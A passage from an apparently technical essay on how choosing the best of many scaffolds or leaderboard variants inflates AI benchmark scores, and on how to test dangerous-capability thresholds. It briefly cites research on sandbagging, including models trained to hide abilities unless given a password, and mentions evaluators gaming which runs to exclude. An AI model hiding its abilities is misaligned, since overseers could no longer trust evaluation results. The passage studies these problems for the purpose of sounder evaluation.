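The two largest adjustments in the audit are for the two benchmarks with fifty tasks. The adjustment for the telecom test is small because its leader was well ahead. Xu and colleagues calculate that keeping the expected inflation below half a point on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,500 tasks.

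### Naming several possible winners

A leaderboard can also report every entry that might be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) does this with multiple comparisons with the best. Roughly, the method estimates how far luck alone could plausibly put any rival ahead of the truly best model, and drops only models that trail by more than that. The remaining set contains the best model with 95% probability. In tests on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, these sets contained 8 to 35 models. The model with the highest score was truly the best in 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the task. However, naming the wrong winner may matter very little to a user if thirty models are almost equally good.

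The evaluator's twenty scaffolds scored between 36% and 60% on fifty tasks. If their errors are independent, the margin is about 26 points, so such a set would include all twenty. If half of the error variance is common to all the scaffolds, the margin falls to 19 points, and the set would exclude those that scored 40% or less. She could use the set to decide which scaffolds to test again, but not to estimate how high the best true rate is.

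The size of such a set also depends on what counts as a separate observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 combinations of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as the sample, because a user may care about subjects that are not on the test, three models could each have ranked fourth. SWE-bench Verified presents a similar problem for someone who wants to know about software projects in general, because its tasks come from 12 repositories.

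All these intervals are meant for a single look at the results, but people check leaderboards repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and recomputed 95% rank intervals 200 times as results arrived. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of runs. They propose intervals that remain valid at every look, built from bets like those of the gambler described earlier. The guarantee holds only if the list of models is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a leaderboard that new entrants can join after seeing the scores.

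### Variants that nobody else sees

A published leaderboard entry may already be the best of several variants its provider tested privately. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found evidence of this on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by having users choose between pairs of answers. A 100-point lead in these ratings means winning about 64% of the time. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Providers could see the private ratings, release one variant and leave the others unpublished. According to the abstract of the paper's later conference version, one provider tested 27 variants before a single public model appeared in second place. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

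To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the published margins of error. That is correct, but a provider who can publish the higher of two ratings still gains from chance. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11. On average, the higher rating of two identical copies is then 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 is a little over 20 points too high.

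LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the experiment, because a margin of 21 points corresponds to only about 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. LMArena objected more strongly to a simulated gain that had little to do with luck. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing twenty variants raises the best rating by about 50 points, and in another that testing ten raises it by 100. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. If the best of twenty is 50 points above the average, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 27. With standard errors between 5 and 11 points, luck accounts for only 2 to 8 of the 50 points under the formula for configurations that differ. The rest would be real differences in how much users like the variants.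 A provider who may submit only one variant still loses that advantage, even if its models are better on average.

LMArena also argued that new votes soon eliminate the inflation. New votes work like a held-out test if the rating uses only them. If the rating also counts the votes used to choose which variant to release, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the inflation. In its reply, LMArena promised that when a model was chosen from more than ten variants tested in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), Arena marks the rating of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". Providers can still test several private variants and receive the results privately.

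The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the site's original operator, published rules for unreleased models that describe private testing but do not mention multiple variants. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, adds a sentence that allows them. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and allow each provider perhaps three variants at a time. By the formula for equally good candidates, testing three variants instead of 27 would cut the inflation by a little more than half.

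Private variants can also differ in how closely they fit the voters' tastes. Before its Llama 4 release, Meta submitted Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The leaderboard's operator said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Its rating was misleading because it did not describe the standard model that people could download. More votes would not have lowered the rating, because new voters have much the same tastes as earlier ones.

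Training on a leaderboard's own data can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues found that when Chatbot Arena data made up 70% of a model's training examples, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human votes. If it does apply, testing on new prompts from the same users would not reveal that the score was inflated.

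Willison criticised the operator's first response for not addressing the discarded scores. Those scores would have shown how well each provider's models usually do, and outsiders would need them to estimate the inflation.

### What an evaluator can use

An evaluator who has kept the results of all twenty scaffolds on all fifty tasks can apply the m-out-of-N bootstrap to them, with 33 tasks per resample. How well it would work depends on how much the scaffolds differ. For an average true rate of 30% and independent errors, the normal formulas give these averages in percentage points:

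| Spread of true rates | True inflation | Bootstrap adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The method would correct most of the inflation, and she wouldn't need to know the spread, as she would for shrinkage. But it assumes that she fixed the list of scaffolds in advance, as does the bootstrap for simultaneous bounds.

The sizes of the leaderboard adjustments are a poor guide to the adjustment her own search needs. Leaderboard entries use different models from different companies, some far better than others, while her scaffolds all run one model and may be near-copies of one another. Even the two benchmarks with fifty tasks differ from her test in the number of entries and how they score each task.

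The audit also measures only the last round of selection. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each with a true success rate of 78%, and submits the one that scores best. Its score would be 2 to 3 points too high before anyone ranks it against other teams, depending on how correlated the versions' random errors are. That is at least twice the published adjustment of 0.9 points, and resampling the public results cannot reveal it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting and adaptive submissions can add this kind of bias.

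Resampling also cannot separate ability from tuning to the benchmark. If a team has added instructions that fix ten specific tasks, its entry solves those tasks whenever they appear in a resample, which raises its bootstrap scores just as real skill would. The evaluator can tell the two apart better than a leaderboard reader can, because she knows which instructions she wrote after seeing which failures and can test the scaffold on new tasks.

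## What guidelines and model reports require and disclose

Readers of an evaluation report learn how many scaffolds the evaluator tried and discarded only if she discloses it. Several organisations have published advice on running or reporting tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly to prevent weak elicitation. Some also tell evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. Little of this advice would let a reader work out how much luck affected the choice of the reported configuration.

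### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR's elicitation guidelines from March 2024 were an early attempt to address both problems. The evaluator improves the model's prompts, tools and training on a development suite, then reports a score on a separate test suite. The evaluator can stop making improvements after addressing every major type of failure, or the top five if new types keep appearing. METR described the recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

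METR says an evaluator with several fine-tuned models or scaffolds should use the best-performing one, which she may find by running several and picking the one that shows the highest capabilities. METR doesn't specify which suite to use for this comparison, and using the test suite can undo the benefit of having two suites. If five versions each have a true success rate of 30% and she compares them on fifty test tasks, the highest score will be about 7.5 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. METR also allows her to narrow the field first, for example to the versions that did best on another benchmark. This avoids the inflation only if a single version remains and the benchmark shares no tasks with the test suite.

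METR treats a development score well above the test score as a possible sign of overfitting. With small suites, this check often misses the inflation caused by selection. If each suite has fifty tasks, the scores of an untuned scaffold with a true success rate of 30% can differ by up to 18 points and still fall within the usual 95% range. Picking the best of twenty equally good scaffolds inflates the development score by 12 points on average, so it produces a gap of more than 18 points only about one time in five. If evaluators suspect overfitting, METR suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

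A companion protocol covers cases where a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, but the confidence interval still includes the threshold. The evaluator should either rerun all the tasks until the interval is below the threshold, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. Reruns don't add tasks, so they can narrow the interval only so far. With fifty tasks, a true rate of 30%, and equal contributions to the variance from tasks and runs, a valid interval can't shrink to less than about 9 points on either side of the score. The protocol's instruction doesn't correct for having chosen among several versions.

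### Repairing failures during the test

METR's procedure also departs from a clean held-out test by letting the evaluator correct some failures after seeing the test results. These are "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the task instructions, rather than real limitations of the model. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the failure as a success. An attacker would soon fix such a bug, so leaving the failure in the score would understate what the model can do.

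These repairs can give quite different scores, however, and a good deal depends on whether she has classified the failures correctly. Take a scaffold with a true success rate of 30% when it works properly, and suppose she classifies seven of its fifty test runs as spurious failures. These are the average scores that follow:

| What the seven runs really were | Left as failures | Rerun once | Counted as successes |
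|---|---|---|---|
| Runs spoiled by a bug | 26% | 30% | 40% |
| Ordinary failures | 30% | 34% | 44% |

Rerunning the seven tasks gives the right answer if a bug spoiled the original runs. Counting those runs as successes assumes that the model would have solved all seven, when on average it would have solved two. If the runs were ordinary failures, rerunning them gives the model a second attempt at tasks it failed. The evaluator could avoid most of this bias by applying the fix and rerunning all fifty tasks, including those the model solved. The average would then be 30% in both cases, unless the fix happened to suit these tasks.

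In *Resources*, the page that introduces the guidelines, METR warns that scores may be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and too low if they overlook failures that would be easy to fix. The guidelines also define spurious failures fairly narrowly. The fix should work for nearly all tasks, and if a failure comes from the model's habits, an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot it. The outside review that METR describes covers runs that still count as failures. The reviewer confirms that each of these has an explanation and that the evaluator was right not to repair it, but nobody has to confirm that the repaired failures were spurious.

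METR also says that evaluators should not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat to lower the total score, and it regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may alter and rerun a task because its successes look spurious only if they find a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task is easier than they thought. METR is guarding against developers who want a dangerous model to look harmless. The drawback is that honest mistakes will tend to raise the score, which is acceptable only if wrongly flagging a safe model does less harm than missing a dangerous one.

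### What STREAM asks for

A reporting standard can reveal selection, though it can't prevent it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, starting with benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria measure how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, and most have a minimum level and a level for full credit.

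A report must list its elicitation methods, including prompts, tools, scaffolding and sampling strategies such as taking the best of several answers. Full credit requires much more detail, including the process for designing prompts, the limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings such as temperature. The report must also give suitable summary statistics for its results, with a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, and must state the number of evaluation runs to get full credit.

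STREAM's criteria do not include the number of configurations tried or the use of held-out tasks. An evaluator whose best scaffold of twenty solved 21 of fifty tasks could therefore meet the requirements on elicitation and uncertainty by describing that scaffold in full and giving the ordinary 95% interval of 28% to 57%, without mentioning the other nineteen. That interval would be correct if she had chosen the scaffold in advance. Readers could apply the Bonferroni correction described earlier only if they knew how many scaffolds she had tried.

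Another criterion comes closer by requiring a report to give results under major alternative test conditions, such as different safeguards or access to tools, or to state that nobody tried any. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking. They also cite the private leaderboard variants described by Singh and colleagues, and warn that similar practices could appear in safety testing. A developer that wants a low score might publish its weakest configuration, so a full count of configurations would help readers detect selection in either direction. A list of major conditions does not give that count, because it can leave out dozens of slightly different prompts and scaffolds.

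The standard's example passages, about an invented AI system, show how selection can go unreported. In one, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. They test their methods on a representative subset of the test items and then refine them, but it is unclear from the passage whether they exclude this subset from the final score. Readers also can't infer the number of attempts from the number of hours. In that time, six people could build five scaffolds by hand or use software to try thousands of prompts.

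The same passage describes generating five answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score, then generating up to three more for questions with low scores. If answers are either right or wrong, this amounts to pass@8, so a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time would count as solved 94% of the time. A novice with eight versions of a laboratory protocol often can't tell which one works, so the report should label such a score as the result of eight attempts checked against the answer key.

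Another passage reports an average score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. This is almost exactly the interval that variation between runs alone would produce. The figures imply a test of about 32 questions, and allowing for luck in the choice of questions would widen the interval from 5 points on either side to about 8. The best run scored 68.8%, which the passage links to a more "academic" wording of the prompt. But the best of ten runs with the same wording would score about 60% on average, so more than half of that run's lead over the average could be luck. The evaluator would have to test the wording again, preferably on other questions, to find out whether it helped.

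McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum as well as the mean because one dangerous answer can do great harm. This is a good reason to report the most dangerous individual answer, but a weaker one for reporting the best score from a full run of the test, because someone who asks a new question gets an ordinary run rather than the best one.

### Separate tasks in government guidance

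Government institutes have been more explicit about held-out tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It warns that elicitation can underestimate a model's abilities by missing what the model can do, or overestimate them by overfitting. It says evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on different data from the data used for the final results, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

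The recommended starting point is to divide the items into three non-overlapping sets. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items is for experimenting by hand. A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the items is for comparing prompts and settings. The remaining 20% to 30% form an evaluation set, which nobody should look at until tuning is complete. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. If published, these records would give readers most of what they need to judge the selection.

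The suggested proportions suit large benchmarks better than small ones. With fifty tasks, the evaluation set would have about twelve. If the winner solved five of these (42%), the 95% lower bound for its true success rate would be 18%. The Bonferroni bound was 23% for a winner that was chosen from a fixed list of twenty and had the same score on all fifty tasks. Holding out 25 tasks would give a bound of about 24% for a score of 40%. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of a set usually matters more, so an evaluator with few tasks should hold out more than the suggested share. The held-out bound also remains valid after an adaptive search, unlike the Bonferroni bound for a fixed list.

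Evaluators can also use the exploratory set to check for technical faults by comparing their results with scores published by the developer or others. With only five items, a score near 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so this check can reveal only severe faults. If the developer reported the best score from many configurations, an unbiased test should give a lower score, and evaluators who keep looking for faults until their score matches will reproduce the developer's inflated score.

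The following table compares what the documents ask for. The entry on uncertainty for METR comes from its companion protocol.

| | METR's 2024 guidelines | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for tuning and reporting | Yes, two suites | Not among the criteria | Yes, three sets |
| Number of configurations tried | Not requested | Not among the criteria | Records of settings tried and discarded |
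| How the final one was chosen | Best-performing version | Process of designing prompts, for full credit | Reasons for the final choice |
| Uncertainty | Interval when testing against a threshold | Interval or similar measure; number of runs for full credit | Interval or similar measure |

The Network refers readers to the elicitation protocol of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for more detail on the three-way split. In its summary of that protocol, AISI lists a suitable baseline, a pilot study, a specified type of analysis and precautions against data leakage. Researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. A complete internal record of these results would also let AISI count how many configurations it chose each winner from. That count could be large, because AISI also tells researchers in the protocol to try every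 prompting technique that might improve performance.

Many of the practices in the Network's document apply to agents, but it doesn't cover agents in detail. For scaffold design and similar questions, it points to other sources, including METR's example protocol and a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026 and describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The Network's document also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A badly inflated score would be hard to reproduce, because repeating the evaluation on new tasks would usually give a lower score.

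### Developers' reports

McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports often omit basic methodological details, and that teams may have to complete their tests under intense time pressure. Such details matter for interpreting results like one in an OpenAI report, where a version of o1 with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than a version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to remove safeguards may have weakened the model. The difference could also be luck, since the version with safeguards would score higher about half the time if the two were equally capable. Readers can judge the difference for themselves if the report gives both scores with their uncertainty. Reporting only the higher score adds a small winner's curse.

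Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "max effort". Anthropic later corrected this to "high effort". To name a best setting, the company must have compared at least two levels of effort. Extra effort may not help on this test. But if four levels had been equally good, any of them could have come first by chance, and the top score would have been about one standard error too high on average.

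Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how scores contribute to decisions about thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The biological and chemical testing included both human-run and automated evaluations, and luck in any one score matters less when a judgement draws on several kinds of evidence.

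In another case, a model did score within the range associated with a threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards reached the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. These objections concern what the test measures, so adding tasks or correcting for selection would not resolve them. But the objection to simulated targets would apply equally to a low score. Under STREAM, a report should state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators registered, before testing, the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. Both requirements make it harder to discount only the unwelcome results.

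Comparisons between companies add another source of selection bias. In the same card, Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards. Each figure may be the best result of a search of unknown size, and the company that searched most will tend to look strongest even if its model is no better.

Frequent releases also make it hard to keep tasks unused. Anthropic published its cards for versions 5 and 5.1 in June and September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. An evaluator who improved her scaffold after each release would need three held-out sets in five months to run every test on unused tasks.

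### Too little elicitation

The guidelines understandably emphasize finding strong configurations, because a weak one can lower a score by far more than luck usually raises it. AISI says that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar finding that a single technique, such as training in tool use, can make a model rival a significantly larger one. They also warn that safeguards can suppress dangerous abilities during testing, even though an attacker could still recover them. A model that refuses every task scores zero, and correcting for the winner's curse does not make that score more informative.

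Google DeepMind acknowledges in its 2025 safety paper that some further improvement will always be possible. This makes it hard to know when to stop trying to improve a model's performance. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. METR accepts that another team might still try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week.

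METR would ideally have a second team check the declaration by trying to improve the score significantly. This is a good test of whether the first team did too little, but it is also a new search. Suppose none of the 100 strategies has an effect and the second team tries them all on the same 50 test tasks. If the true success rate is 30% and the errors are independent, the best strategy will score about 46%, and the first team would appear to have missed 16 percentage points of capability that do not exist. The second team should therefore choose its best strategy on other tasks, then compare it with the original configuration on tasks that neither team has used.

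METR took a similar precaution when it measured the gains from its own elicitation work, using new tasks because earlier ones had informed the design of its scaffolds. It still warned that the new tasks might be too closely matched to the abilities of the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect of elicitation. But it also thought significantly better elicitation was probably possible, especially with access to a model's weights.

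## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards once its model can solve 40% of tasks like those in the running example. Real danger thresholds are seldom this exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds has a fairly precise numerical definition, and that the company does not say how it will measure that one. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues give an example of a possible numerical threshold, a model whose code spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. They advise settling the threshold before testing, because disputes do much more harm after the results are known.

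Reaching 40% would not by itself prove that the model is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is different from helping a novice build a weapon. The evaluator's statistical question is only whether any configuration within an attacker's reach has a true success rate above 40%.

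### How often luck sets off a false alarm

If all twenty scaffolds truly solve 30% of tasks, the model has not crossed the threshold, but each scaffold still has an 8.5% chance of scoring at least 40% on fifty tasks. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is $1-(1-0.085)^{20}$, the 83% calculated earlier. If the scaffolds share half of the error variance, the chance is about 46%. An evaluator who compares the best raw score with the threshold will therefore raise a false alarm about half the time or more.

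She then freezes the winning scaffold and runs it on 200 fresh tasks. It should solve about 60, with a standard deviation of 6.5, so 80 would be about three standard deviations above the expected score. The exact chance of reaching 80 is 0.17%, or about 1 in 600. With fifty fresh tasks, the chance of reaching the same percentage would be 8.5%, the same as for any single scaffold on fifty tasks.

### How a re-test can miss a real crossing

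If one scaffold has a true rate of 45% and the other nineteen stay at 30%, the model is now over the threshold. The strong scaffold solves 22.5 of the fifty selection tasks on average, but the highest-scoring of the others solves about 21, and sometimes several more. If errors are independent and ties are broken at random, the binomial distribution gives the strong scaffold only a 63% chance of being selected. Common luck would help here too, raising the chance to about 88% if it makes up half of the error variance.

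When the strong scaffold does win, it scores at least 40% on 200 fresh tasks 93% of the time, so re-testing only the winner detects the crossing in 59% of searches. It is even worse to treat the winner's re-test as a verdict on the whole model. If she declares the threshold not crossed whenever the winner's 95% upper bound is below 40%, she will be wrong to do so in about a third of searches, nearly always because the search picked a weaker scaffold and she measured it accurately.

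Re-testing a shortlist corrects most of these misses. In the next table, she declares a crossing if any re-tested scaffold scores at least 40% on the 200 fresh tasks.

| Scaffolds re-tested | Strong scaffold included | Crossing detected | False alarm if all are at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 63% | 59% | 0.2% |
| Top three | 85% | 79% | 0.5% |
| Top five | 92% | 86% | 0.8% |
| All twenty | 100% | 93% | 3.3% |

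Testing three scaffolds instead of one makes false alarms three times as likely, but they are still rare. The highest of the three scores is a biased estimate, so the evaluator can use it to raise the alarm but not as a measure of the model's capability.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how evaluators miss crossings, taking the highest level of danger that any test detects as the estimate. If the model's true level is $y$ and the threshold is $T$, the chance of detecting the crossing is

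$$1-\exp\left(-\int_T^{y} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r(u)$ measures how sensitive the tests are at level $u$. With a constant sensitivity of 0.2 per point, a model 5 points over the threshold is detected 63% of the time and one 10 points over it 86% of the time. Detection therefore tends to lag behind the crossing. But the model assumes that tests for a level above the true one always fail, so its estimates can only be too low. That assumption does not hold for the best score from a search.

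### How many tasks it takes to prove a crossing

A cut-off at exactly 40% works well in these examples because no scaffold's true rate is close to it. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on approving manufacturing processes, shows that when the true level equals the threshold, comparing an estimate with the threshold amounts to flipping a coin, however much data is collected. Requiring the lower confidence bound to be above the threshold makes false approvals rarer, but a process then has to be further above the threshold to pass, especially with small samples.

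The same is true for the evaluator. To show with 95% confidence that a scaffold is above 40%, she needs at least 92 successes in 200 fresh tasks, or 46%. A scaffold with a true rate of 45% manages that only 41% of the time. The number of tasks needed for a given chance of success is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{T(1-T)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-T}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $T$ the threshold. For an error of 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of success (80% power), $z_\beta$ is 0.842. With $p=0.45$ and $T=0.40$, the result is about 600 tasks. If she tests all twenty scaffolds with a Bonferroni correction, $z_\alpha$ rises to 2.807 and each scaffold needs about 1,290 tasks.

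She also has to test the right scaffold. These are the overall chances of proving the crossing under several plans:

| Plan after the search | New tasks | Runs | Crossing proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the winner | 600 | 600 | 51% |
| Test the top three, with Bonferroni | 850 | 2,550 | 68% |
| Test all twenty, with Bonferroni | 1,290 | 25,800 | 80% |
| Compare the top five on 200 tasks, then test the best on 600 others | 800 | 1,600 | 74% |
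| Compare all twenty on 200 tasks, then test the best on 600 others | 800 | 4,600 | 79% |

The last plan does almost as well as testing every scaffold in full, with less than a fifth of the runs. Finding the strong scaffold in an extra round of comparison takes few tasks because it scores 15 points above the rest. Proving that it is 5 points above the threshold takes many more.

### Why ruling out a crossing takes more evidence

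An evaluator can prove that a model is over the threshold by confirming one configuration that exceeds it, but proving that the model is under requires evidence about every configuration. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura et al., 2019) studies this asymmetry in medical and machine diagnosis, where finding one bad part is enough for a positive result but a clean result requires checking every part.

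Because of this asymmetry, only the lower bounds need correcting for the number of scaffolds. If all twenty scaffolds are below the threshold, any of the twenty lower bounds could wrongly end up above it, so each may have at most a 5%/20 chance of being wrong. If one scaffold is above the threshold, the evaluator can wrongly declare the model safe only if that scaffold's upper bound is too low, so each upper bound may have the full 5% chance of being wrong. Tabata and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses narrower margins above each estimate than below it.

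Even without a correction, all twenty upper bounds must be below 40%. With fifty tasks, this means no scaffold can solve more than 13, which almost never happens when every scaffold's true solve rate is 30%. Assuming independent errors, each scaffold needs about 345 tasks, or 6,900 runs in total, for an 80% chance that all twenty bounds are below 40%.

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculate the smallest average number of runs that any method could need if it may stop early. Their results are for the lowest of several means, but by symmetry they also apply to the highest. For a 5% chance of error, the minimum is

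$$\frac{2.65}{d(\mu_{\max},T)} \quad\text{above the threshold, and}\quad \sum_c \frac{2.65}{d(\mu_c,T)} \quad\text{below it,}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest true rate and $d(p,T)=p\ln\frac{p}{T}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-T}$ measures how easily data can tell a rate of $p$ from one of $T$. A scaffold at 45% needs at least 515 runs to prove a crossing. Ruling one out takes at least 2,450 runs if all twenty scaffolds are at 30%, and about 10,000 if they are all at 35%.

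Kaufmann and colleagues propose an algorithm called Murphy sampling, after Murphy's law, because it chooses each test as if the threshold had been crossed. It draws plausible true rates for all the configurations, redraws until at least one is past the threshold, and then tests the configuration with the most extreme rate. They prove that, in the long run, this divides the runs among configurations in the best proportions, whether or not the threshold has been crossed. The algorithm needs a supply of new tasks because their theory treats every run as an independent draw.

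### Configurations that nobody tried

These calculations cover only the twenty scaffolds on the list, and no correction for selection covers a scaffold that nobody has built. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. Their example is the twentyfold gain mentioned earlier. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error, but with a new scaffold called Project Naptime it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Valid upper bounds for the earlier scaffolds would have been far below 40%, but they would not have applied to Naptime.

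For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluation could in principle be adequate if the evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. It is plausible that evaluators are better at this than amateurs, but much less plausible that they are better than a state. An evaluator who reports that a threshold has not been crossed should therefore say which attackers the finding is meant to cover.

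Evaluators usually allow for untried configurations by adding a safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that evidence of a model's inability is conservative only if developers demonstrate a large margin, since later scaffolds may make the model more dangerous. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations. Shah and colleagues describe a different buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which gives developers time to prepare safeguards as models improve between evaluations. Evaluators need both the margin and the buffer, because a new scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

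Adding a margin requires many more tasks. With a margin of 5 points, every upper bound must be below 35%, and twenty scaffolds with a true rate of 30% need about 1,345 tasks each for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 10 points lowers the limit to 30%, the scaffolds' true rate, so no realistic number of tasks is enough. The right margin is also hard to judge because the gain from further optimisation varies widely. In experiments by Ursekar and colleagues, further optimisation added far less to an established scaffold than to a crude one, and Naptime added 66 points. A margin of 5 points seems defensible only when the search began from strong scaffolds and several more weeks of work have added little on held-out tasks.

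Testing the search itself provides another kind of evidence. The evaluator can run the same search on models known to have the ability and count how often it finds it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls such a model a positive control and argues that nobody can weigh a negative result without one. If $q_1$ is the chance that the search reports a crossing when there is one, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so when there is none, a negative result multiplies the odds of a crossing by

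$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 90%, $q_0$ is 5%, and the evaluator initially thought a crossing was 50% likely. A negative result lowers the probability of a crossing to 9.5%. But she has to estimate $q_1$, and success on nine of ten known-capable models is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, which would leave the probability of a crossing at 29% after a negative result. The calculation treats the entire search as one trial, however many scaffolds it included. As Kaur points out, attempts that build on one another are not independent, so a second trial means starting again with different people and no shared results.

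The choice of control model also matters. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, and found that prompting did not reliably recover them but training on a single correct example did. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that if a control model's hidden ability is trivial to bring out, doing so shows only that the model was an easy test. A search validated on such models could still fail on the model an evaluator is worried about.

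### Inflation as a safety margin

One could argue for leaving the inflation in the score, because a score that is too high at least errs on the safe side. No search finds the best possible scaffold, evaluators can easily miss a crossing, and a miss may be far worse than a false alarm.

However, the size of this margin depends on the search effort and the number of tasks, not on the threat. If twenty scaffolds all have a true success rate of 30%, reporting the best score inflates the result by 12 points on 50 tasks but only 3 on 800, so a developer who measures more carefully gets less protection. A developer who tries only one scaffold gets none, even though this leaves the most scaffolds untested. Inflation also shrinks when the scaffolds' true success rates differ, but such differences suggest that the choice of scaffold matters for this model and that an untried one might do much better.

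False alarms do harm too. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations constrain development unnecessarily and may erode the trust that evaluations will need when a real risk appears. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly notes that its own conservative statistical bounds could lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. If a margin is needed, it should be based on the harm at stake. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for deriving the misuse thresholds themselves from expected harm, taking into account how a developer releases the model.

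The argument is better as a case for using the raw score as a first alarm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends something similar for a government-led project, with the level at which staff must report a capability set well below the level that would pause development. How useful such an alarm is depends on the number of tasks:

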